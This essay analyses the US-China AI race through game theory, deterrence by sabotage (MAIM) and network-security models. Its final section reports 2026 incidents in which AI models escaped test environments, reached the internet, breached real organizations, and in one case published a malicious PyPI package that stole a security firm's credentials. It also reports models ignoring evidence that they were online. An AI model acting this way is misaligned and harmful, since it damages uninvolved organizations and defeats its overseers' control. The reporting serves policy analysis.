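The strongest argument that AI would be different is that an AI system can help build its successor. A leader's progress might therefore speed up until a small head start became an enormous lead, a process often called an intelligence explosion. Part of this loop already exists, since in 2026 AI systems write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research. Capabilities are also advancing quickly.

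To end the race for good, a leader would still have to be far enough ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. Advocates of racing tend to assume that a country that reaches a certain level gains power over everyone below it, even a rival one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it more plausible that a country would need a much larger lead, such as being at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15.

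A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from more than a year, despite American controls on chip exports. The value of such a lead depends on the pace of progress. If AI advanced by one level every six months, a three-month lead would be half a level. If self-improvement brought a new level every week, the same lead would be about 13 levels, close to the gap in the example. A short lead today is therefore good evidence against a decisive advantage at the current pace, but much weaker evidence against one during an intelligence explosion. The gap between released models is also weak evidence about the models that companies keep to themselves.

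Researchers disagree about whether progress could speed up that much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Brundage and Werner arguing that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. But better algorithms, especially ones discovered by AI systems, might escape these limits for a while.

Rivals can also copy a better model, either by training their own on its answers, a method called distillation, or by stealing it outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five would stop the best-equipped government hackers. They doubt that a company could reach level four or five within months, so a state skilled enough to use a stolen model might erase a long lead overnight. AI could improve defenses too, and nobody yet knows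 whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

Even if no rival copies the leading model, a government still has to turn it into military power. According to the Cipher Brief article, the American military can take over a year to certify a vendor and its model, so a lead of two or three months could disappear before soldiers used the system. A government that expected to gain lasting dominance would presumably hurry, but factories and training also take time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which suggests quick military dominance is unlikely. On this view, strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

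To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, the leader would also have to remove its rival's ability to launch a second strike. It would need to find and destroy the rival's submarines and missiles, disable the systems that command them, or defend against them almost perfectly, since a few surviving warheads could destroy the leader's largest cities. AI might help with each. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could locate hidden weapons, and that a country might panic if it merely suspected a rival could do this. But being better at science and software would not by itself make retaliation impossible.

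The evidence so far suggests that a lead of a few months is unlikely to give a decisive advantage unless progress becomes much faster. This doesn't make the race safe, because a government that believes the first to win can end the race for good will have the same reasons to race or attack whether or not it is right. The advocates of the hydrogen bomb also acted on what they believed about a Soviet lead.

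### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would be a mistake even if a decisive advantage were possible. Their first objection is that AI brings five largely independent dangers: an AI system with the wrong aims taking power, misuse by whoever controls AI, preventive war, the gradual breakdown of institutions under repeated shocks, and a slow handover of power to AI systems that behave as their users intend. Technical work on giving AI the right aims would remove only the first. If each danger had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23 percent, and removing the first danger would lower it only to about 19 percent. Caution would still be needed after one side had won, because some of these dangers would remain.

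Their other objections concern time. Laws, treaties and public debate can't speed up as much as research can. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems. Tests that reveal dangerous behavior are of little use to a developer who can't stop without risking defeat. And a country that lost control of its AI during an intelligence explosion would not have a decisive advantage over anyone.

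Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize the argument by revising their payoff table in two steps.

| Outcome | As advocates of racing see it | After counting the dangers | After doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both show restraint | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Show restraint alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, since it does no better than restraint if the rival holds back. But it still does better if the rival races, so under their final payoffs a country with any doubt about its rival should race. Their reasoning supports cutting the payoff for racing alone further. They lower it only because they doubt that racing alone would bring a decisive advantage, yet most of the dangers they describe would also threaten a country that raced alone. If those dangers took off another point, racing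 alone would be worth 2 and the game would be a stag hunt, in which a country should hold back if it is more than half sure that its rival will.

They also argue that racing can persuade a rival that it must race too, so a country that fears a race can start one. Writing in July 2025, they did not think a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They cite Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence that China was trying to win such a race.

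This influence favors restraint only if it is strong enough. Suppose a rival has a 30 percent chance of holding back if a country races. Under the final payoffs in the table, racing is then worth 1.6. If restraint raises that chance to 70 percent, restraint is worth 2.1 and is the better choice. If it raises the chance only to 50 percent, restraint is worth 1.5, slightly less than racing.

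## Can deterrence by threat work as it did with nuclear weapons?

A government that doesn't trust its rival to hold back could threaten to stop the rival by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff built on such threats and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, using methods that range from covert interference to physical attacks on data centers. If every state expects this, none should make such a bid.

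MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites a forerunner of the idea, a 2023 Time article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to frontier AI development. Countries that signed the agreement would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty, because each state would act to protect itself.

Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it is both. They expect states to threaten each other's superintelligence projects in any case, and they recommend ways to make this less dangerous, such as talks about limits, inspections and agreed steps of escalation. The prediction could be right even if the recommendations failed.

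### What the threat requires

For the threat to work, a rival must be able to detect the project, know when to act, be willing to act, and be able to attack successfully. The conflict must also stay limited, or it could do more harm than the project it was meant to stop.

A short calculation shows how much this asks. Let W be what a state gains, compared with holding back, if its bid for dominance succeeds, and let L be what it loses if a rival stops it. If q is the chance of being stopped, the threat deters the bid when

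q > W / (W + L).

| L, when W is 10 | Chance of being stopped must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 83% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 10% |

Nuclear retaliation belongs in the bottom row because it would do so much damage that even a small chance of it is enough to deter. Sabotage belongs nearer the top. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, objected that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it. L is then close to zero, so the state has little to lose by continuing.

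The chance of being stopped may also be lower than it looks, because several steps must all succeed. Suppose a rival has an 80 percent chance of detecting the project in time, a 60 percent chance of then being willing to attack, and a 70 percent chance of success if it does. The rival has only a 34 percent chance of stopping the project, so L would have to be about twice W to deter the bid.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its rivals could infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to delay such a state, but a weaker defense of deterrence, which is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary.

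### Deterring use and deterring development

Nuclear deterrence allows a rival to own weapons and threatens it only if it uses them. MAIM has to act much earlier.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that could lead to dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response must do | Cause unbearable damage | Stop or seriously delay the project |
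| What a state must know | That an attack has begun, and whose it is | How far a rival's research has advanced |
| What must stay exposed | Each side's cities | Each side's AI projects |

The two are most alike in the last row. Jervis counted a shield over a country's cities as an offensive weapon. By the same reasoning, a bunker around a data center would be an offensive measure under MAIM, although it could not hurt anyone by itself.

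The timing of deterrence is very different in an AI race. A state can still launch a second strike after a nuclear attack, but it may have nothing left to threaten with if it waits until a rival dominates it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* draws the same contrast.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. It was clear which acts would bring retaliation, attacks were visible, and the victim would know who had attacked. Enough weapons would survive to retaliate, and they would almost certainly get through. The weapons did not launch themselves, and both sides understood all of this. They think AI does not meet the conditions of clear limits, visible attacks, known attackers and shared understanding, and they are unsure whether it meets the other three.

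Hendrycks and Khoja object that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a dangerous project without waiting for an attack, and the disruption works whether or not anyone knows who did it. Their reply deals with attribution, but it makes visibility more important, because a state that has to act early needs better warning than one that can wait. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects to the comparison with nuclear deterrence because peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, while under MAIM both sides would be ready to strike first.

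MAIM also assumes that the winner of an AI race might defeat a nuclear deterrent. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming attack. Nobody could test such an attack in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and cut its control systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop smuggled bombs or underwater drones. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that lost the AI race could still deter conquest by threatening to retaliate, so it would have much less reason to attack beforehand. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, and they may not agree with Fearon.

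### The precedent of Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make material for a bomb. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, so the attack was preventive action, meaning force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. An attack on a superintelligence project would have the same purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, though they call it preemption, which usually means striking just before an expected attack.

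Threats against development are decades old. Wildeford and Delaney point out that building a bomb is already a red line for countries outside the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MAIM is closer to the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than to the standoff between the superpowers.

That effort has had mixed results. Osirak was a single large target in a known place, and Israel destroyed it in one raid. Iraq then turned to a secret program to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, but Iran kept enriching uranium. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

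Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when these attacks took place, whereas the United States and China both have them, and under MAIM each would threaten the other with sabotage for years. The existing theory of preventive war can describe that situation, but the cases above provide little evidence about whether such threats would keep the peace between two nuclear powers.

### Would a rival carry out the threat?

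Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that deterrence by threat would work as it did with nuclear weapons. Policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss the danger as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop work that looks harmless. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

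Current norms also protect AI projects from attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments now treat training a model as normal and a missile strike on a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the stakes better, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

A country can deter sabotage by threatening something worse. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mueller adds that threatening to retaliate in kind would not work well against a country that is behind, since it might gladly lose its own AI projects in exchange for destroying the leader's. Secrecy would make sabotage more tempting, because a victim can't punish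 an attacker it can't identify, but attacks small enough to hide will often do less damage.

China might also not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and focus on using them. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that stealing a model is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. If so, the mildest form of MAIM may be ordinary espionage, which needs no threat of war.

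The country that is ahead, as well as the one behind, might attack its rivals' projects, in its case to keep its lead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages as well as to deny them to others.

### Finding the project and setting a limit

For deterrence to work, a rival must be able to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary research. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centers are an unreliable guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a model that cost much less than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Progress might also be too fast, and spread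 across too many laboratories, for intelligence agencies to follow. Spying is also dangerous because an agent who finds out how far a rival has progressed may also find out how to catch up.

Arnold worries that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence and order an attack. They might also miss an important new model design and respond too late.

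The less likely a state is to miss a rival's real bid for dominance, the more likely it is to attack a harmless project. Suppose that a state would lose 100 if a rival came to dominate it, that an attack would stop a real bid 70 percent of the time, and that attacking would bring a loss of 35, mostly because of the risk of escalation. The state should attack if it is more than 50 percent sure that the bid is real, because 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. If covert sabotage reduces the loss from attacking to 7, the state should attack once it is 10 percent sure. Covert sabotage therefore makes the threat more believable, but nine in ten of the projects that only just reach that threshold would be harmless.

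Even perfect information would not settle where the limit should be. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a country approaches superintelligence in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the limit at an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. That limit is clear in principle, but coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, as Rendall and colleagues note, so a foreign government would have to judge how much of the work people were still doing.

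David Abecassis of MIRI argues that MAIM works only if there is a level of AI progress that rivals can detect and stop in time. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he fears that AI recursively improving AI could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could help states enforce earlier limits if waiting for this recursion proved too late.

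They also argue that a limit can work even if it is vague. American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without saying exactly how destructive, and no country has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But everyone would notice such an attack, and a vague limit is harder to enforce on research that rivals can barely see.

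### Hardening and the pull toward early attack

A developer could protect its project from sabotage by moving it underground, spreading the work over many sites or improving security. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would then succeed, and note that a country can rebuild a destroyed data center. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

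Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that they are difficult to bury. They add that most laboratories have lax security, that the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt, and that fixing these weaknesses would take time and slow the developer down. The two sides are partly discussing different tasks, since crippling a country's whole AI industry would take a major war, but delaying one large project might not, at least while such projects depend on a few enormous sites.

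Protection can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Suppose the state in the earlier example, for which using sabotage subtracts 7 from its payoff, is 30 percent sure that a bid is real. It can attack now, or wait until it knows and attack only if the bid is real. Suppose also that hardening would cut an attack's chance of success from 70 to 30 percent. The table gives the state's expected gain compared with never attacking.

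| | Attack now | Wait for certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer leaves the project exposed | 14 | 18.9 |
| The developer is about to harden it | 14 | 6.9 |
| The developer has already hardened it | 2 | 6.9 |

If the project stays exposed, the state can wait. If the developer is about to harden it, the state is better off attacking now, even though it thinks the project is probably harmless. Once the project is hardened, the state waits again, but it would then have only a 30 percent chance of stopping a real bid.

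This helps explain why experts give opposite advice. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend avoiding any hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, while Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities so that nobody can launch a successful first strike. In this example, both arrangements are stable once in place, and the danger comes from moving between them. *Against racing to AGI*, which prefers deterrence to racing, similarly warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which it considers dangerously unstable.

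Keeping projects exposed to attack would not be easy either. Mueller points out that private companies own most of the American AI industry and that many of its parts are redundant. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states might agree to concentrate their computing power so that they remain vulnerable to each other. Each government would then have to make its companies easier to attack and trust that its rival had done the same.

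According to AI Frontiers, if each country thinks the other will attack at the first suspicion of a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first. Jervis earlier described the same pressure in crises where striking first brings a large advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but say that this danger comes from superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. They are probably right that the temptation would exist anyway. An open doctrine of sabotage could weaken or strengthen it, depending on whether states also adopt the inspections and agreed limits that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. Without those measures, both sides would be ready to attack on little evidence.

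### When sabotage is the equilibrium

In a June 2026 RAND paper, Root models the US-China AI race as a series of games. The first is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

This is a serious problem for MAIM, because a threat works only if it comes with a believable promise to leave a rival that complies alone. In Root's first game, a country that gave up its bid for dominance would expect its rival to sabotage it anyway. MAIM therefore works only if states prefer not to sabotage a rival that holds back, perhaps because sabotage is costly or could lead to war.

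Root then adds features one at a time. Repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come with an AGI breakthrough each strengthen the incentives to compete and make the situation less stable. Classical theory would predict the result for wonder weapons. The result for repeated play is more surprising, but Oye's condition may help explain it, since gains in AI from one round can carry over and change the payoffs of the next.

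The last model includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not share its makers' aims. These risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation, much as a large enough shared danger turns the earlier RAND model by Abraham and colleagues into a stag hunt. Fearon sees a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union came to realize that they both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

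### Reassurance instead of threats

Several RAND researchers would rather reduce the reasons for an attack than threaten one. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each country would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

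Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers a chance of total dominance. Mazarr thinks both governments' behavior so far fits this pattern, because neither seems to expect a sudden and decisive defeat, but concedes that a single clear threshold could change their minds. An intelligence explosion could create such a threshold, and resilience built for gradual change might then be too slow.

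*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could reassure rivals who believed it was about to gain a decisive advantage. Showing them that it would not use its lead to trample them might keep them from starting a preventive war. In the earlier example where sabotage carried only a small penalty, a state that feared a loss of 100 would attack when it was 10 percent sure that a bid was real. If reassurance halved the feared loss, the state would need to be 20 percent sure. The commitment problem that Fearon described in 1995 makes such reassurance difficult. The United States would be asking rivals to trust its intentions just when it was about to become strong enough to ignore them, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia, for example, would be reassured by American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

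## Does network security already describe the problem?

An AI race could do great harm through carelessness as well as deliberate sabotage. Economists studying airlines and computer networks developed a theory of how one party's carelessness endangers the parties connected to it. The theory anticipates some results that writers on AI have presented as new, but it doesn't include the lead that a developer in an AI race might gain by being careless.

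### Why a careless neighbor makes caution less worthwhile

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag that held it had started in Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, ask how this kind of danger affects an airline's incentive to screen bags. Screening protects an airline from its own passengers' luggage, but not from a bag that another airline passes on.

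In the basic model, two identical parties decide at the same time whether to pay c for protection. An unprotected party suffers a loss L directly with probability p. An unprotected party also causes the other to suffer that loss with probability q, even if the other is protected. Each party can suffer the loss only once, just as a plane can explode only once. Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.5, L is 100 and c is 15.

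| Outcome for one party | Expected payoff | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Both protect themselves | −c | −15 |
| Go unprotected while the other protects itself | −pL | −20 |
| Neither has protection | −pL − (1 − p)qL | −60 |
| Protect itself while the other does not | −c − qL | −65 |

This is a stag hunt. Paying 15 for protection removes an expected loss of 20 if the neighbor also protects itself, but only 10 if it does not, because half the time a problem spreading from the neighbor would have caused the loss anyway. In general, protection pays if c is below pL when the neighbor protects itself, and below p(1 − q)L when it does not. In this example, a party should protect itself if it is more than 50 percent sure that its neighbor will.

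The game is different at other costs. If protection costs less than 10, each party buys it whatever the other does. Between 20 and 60, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 60, it is Deadlock, because protection would cost the parties more than it saved them even if both bought it.

When trouble always spreads (q = 1), protecting yourself is worth nothing if your neighbor is careless. Tan's argument that a shared catastrophe gives a country no reason to hold back rests on similar reasoning, and so does the reply that mutual restraint can still be stable. A paper on luggage security had worked out both points more than twenty years earlier.

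### How carelessness and caution spread

The effect of adding parties depends on what spreads between them. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so adding airlines barely changes the danger to each, but a virus can infect every computer on a network. If q is 0.1 and everyone else is careless, an airline will pay up to about 18 to protect itself whether it has one neighbor or a hundred. A computer owner will also pay up to 18 with one neighbor, but only 7.7 with nine and almost nothing with a hundred. An AI system that escaped control and endangered every country would be like the virus, so each developer's reason for caution would weaken as more of the others cut corners.

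Caution can spread as well. Suppose protection costs three computer owners on the same network 16, 17 and 19. The first owner will pay even if the other two are careless, because protection is then worth 16.2. Once the first has paid, protection is worth 18 to the second, and once both have paid, it is worth 20 to the third. If the lowest cost were 17 instead of 16, nobody would have a reason to start. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for this kind of tipping among unequal parties.

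A fairly small penalty can also be enough. In the two-party example, a fine of slightly more than 5 for going unprotected would make protection the better choice even if the other party is unprotected. If unprotected parties had to pay for the damage they passed on to others, it would be worth spending up to 70 on protection. But Kunreuther and Heal doubt that liability would work well in practice, since investigators needed many months to trace the Lockerbie bag. They also suggest that an airline association could require its members to refuse bags from airlines that do not screen. AI developers cannot similarly refuse a rival's system that breaks in by itself.

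### The least careful party, the most careful one, or everyone together

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares three ways safety can depend on many people's efforts. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had studied them in 1983. A city's safety might depend on the combined work of everyone who builds its wall (total effort) or only on the wall's lowest point (weakest link). If the city has several walls, its safety might depend only on the highest one (best shot).

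Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful party. Many levels of care can be stable, up to the level that suits whoever gains least from safety relative to its cost. Under the total-effort and best-shot rules, whoever gains most relative to cost makes all the effort and everyone else free-rides. Adding parties with different costs makes a total-effort system more reliable, but it makes a weakest-link system less reliable because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* matched the theory, with the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

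Misuse of AI fits the weakest-link rule closely. A person who wants help making a weapon will try whichever capable model refuses least, so a strict developer cannot make up for a lax one.

Accidents fit the rule only roughly, because each developer adds a risk of its own. If three developers have independent chances of 1, 1 and 20 percent of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 22 percent. Perfect care by the two careful developers would lower it only to 20 percent, while halving the careless developer's risk would lower it to about 12 percent. Published safety research is closer to total effort, since everyone can use the results, and each developer is tempted to leave the work to others.

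Some people hope that a careful developer will build superintelligence first and then protect everyone else. This resembles best shot, except that under best shot the most careful developer determines the outcome however slow it is, while in a race only the winner's care counts. Suppose three developers take 90, 60 and 30 percent of the care needed, and because carelessness saves time, their chances of winning are 20, 30 and 50 percent. Best shot gives a safety level of 90 percent, weakest link gives 30, and the race gives 51 on average. None of Varian's rules depends on who finishes first, but the outcome in the model by Armstrong and colleagues does.

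Each rule also requires different laws. Under total effort, Varian finds that a court can charge the cost of a failure to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Under weakest link, this does not generally work, so courts need to set a standard of care and hold anyone who falls below it liable. For misuse of AI, this suggests a minimum standard for every developer.

### What a prize adds

In the security models, a careless party saves only the cost of protection, but in an AI race it may also get ahead. Suppose the two parties in the first example also compete for a prize worth 20. If only one is careless, it takes the whole prize; otherwise they split it.

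| Outcome for one party | Security alone | With a prize of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both protect themselves | −15 | −5 |
| Go unprotected while the other protects itself | −20 | 0 |
| Neither has protection | −60 | −50 |
| Protect itself while the other does not | −65 | −65 |

The prize turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, as would any prize above 10. With two parties, the combined model behaves much like the old one with a higher cost of protection, because a party that protects itself gives up half the prize whatever the other does. The fine needed to make protection the better choice in every case rises from 5 to 15.

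It can behave differently with three parties. Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.1, L is 100, protection costs 1 and the prize is 30. The careless developers share the prize, but if everyone is careful, all three share it. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

| Number of careless rivals | Be careful | Be careless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 |
| One | −11 | −13 |
| Two | −20 | −25.2 |

A developer does best to be careless if both rivals are careful, but careful if one rival is already careless. In equilibrium, exactly one of the three identical developers is careless. It gets 10 and the others get −11 each, although all three could have had 9 each.

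This result requires both the prize and the danger. Without the prize, all three developers would protect themselves, and Kunreuther and Heal prove that identical parties in their airline model make the same choice in equilibrium. Without the danger, all three would race. The prize also changes the remedy. In the security model, persuading two developers to be careful gives the third more reason to follow. When there is also a prize, their caution tempts the third to race, because it would have the whole prize to itself.

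The split is still familiar, since it resembles the game of Chicken. Kunreuther and Heal describe something similar for vaccination, where some members of an identical population get vaccinated and the rest rely on them. Combining shared security with a contest can therefore produce new behavior without requiring a new kind of player.

### When defense looks like an attack

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a party that protects itself also makes its neighbors safer, but governments that try to protect their networks may make others less safe. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan (2017) argues that two countries that mean each other no harm will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

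Attacking a particular network takes long preparation, usually including secret access to the target, so a government that only wants the option of attacking still has to break in early. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017) gives the example of Nitro Zeus, an American operation that penetrated Iran's air defense, financial and transport systems in case diplomacy over Iran's nuclear program failed.

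Governments also break into foreign networks to defend themselves. The US National Security Agency got into computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions, and learned their past victims, future targets and tools. But the same access could serve an attack. As Buchanan points out, the hackers who wiped data at the oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does. A government that finds an intruder in an important network therefore can't tell whether the purpose is espionage, defense or preparation for war.

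Kello thinks the security dilemma in cyberspace is worse than the classical one. States used to have reliable information about each other's capabilities even when they doubted each other's intentions, but in cyberspace they often lack reliable information about either. Kello also criticizes Buchanan for paying too little attention to non-state intruders. In 1998, for example, three teenagers broke into US military logistics systems, and officials at first blamed Iraq.

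In Jervis's terms, this is a security dilemma with very poor distinguishability. The same problem affects the sabotage threats behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that broke into a rival's AI laboratory only to check its progress could gain the access needed to sabotage the work, and the rival would have reason to expect sabotage.

### AI systems that entered outside networks

In 2026, AI systems began breaking into real organizations without anyone ordering them to. In July, OpenAI models got out of an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well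 as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. The prompts described an offline simulation, but a mistake in an environment run by the testing contractor Irregular had left an internet connection open.

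One of these cases closely resembles contagion. The model Claude Mythos 5 found a reference to a nonexistent software package in a fictional company's setup instructions. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The hidden code collected credentials from this company, which the model had not known existed, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

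Kunreuther and Heal describe the same weakness in computer networks, where owners can guard against outside attacks but not against a virus from a source they trust. Anthropic believes the company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe.

Other incidents spread through a shared supplier. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during tests run by Irregular. Irregular confirmed that the same issue lay behind breaches by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, notes that OpenAI's case with Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face breach. If four developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of such a lapse, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. That would rise to one time in ten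 if the lapse came from a single supplier they all used. Kunreuther and Heal's basic model doesn't include shared suppliers, because each party in it has a separate source of risk.

The incidents also differ from the model in that most of the harm fell on organizations that were not racing to build AI and did not pose a similar danger to the developers. Caution by these organizations would not give a developer more reason to be careful, so the problem is closer to pollution than to a stag hunt, and liability may suit it better than coordination. Another difference is that some victims could have protected themselves, since several of the intrusions used weak passwords or services that required no login.

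In the model, a careless neighbor gives a party less reason to protect itself. Yet Anthropic became more careful after OpenAI's disclosure in July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review, after finding signs that its own models might have reached the internet. This is consistent with the model, because Anthropic had also learned that its own risk was higher than it had thought. In the two-party example, doubling p from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the value of protection beside a careless neighbor from 10 to 20, which is more than protection costs.

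These cases provide little evidence about whether racing makes developers careless. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its contractor and poor monitoring. By September, it also blamed the models, which had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Closing the accidental connection would not have prevented all the unauthorized actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

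By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity," according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company labeled two of its newly disclosed incidents "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. Such delays make liability harder to apply. They also add to Buchanan's problem, because a government that finds a foreign AI system in its network may not know whether it is an attack or a badly run test.

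The breaches were also a mild version of the warning shot that Tan discusses. Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it, while President Trump and the heads of Nvidia and Meta pushed back against new regulation. The endorsements fit a stag hunt, but they are non-binding statements until the companies actually slow down.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

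OpenAI argued after the Hugging Face breach that models with advanced hacking skills could also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed. Whether this makes networks safer depends on how fast the flaws are fixed. If AI finds 100 serious flaws a month in a piece of software and its maintainers fix 60, the list of known, unfixed flaws grows by 40 a month. The software may be improving, but anyone who obtains the longer list can do more damage.

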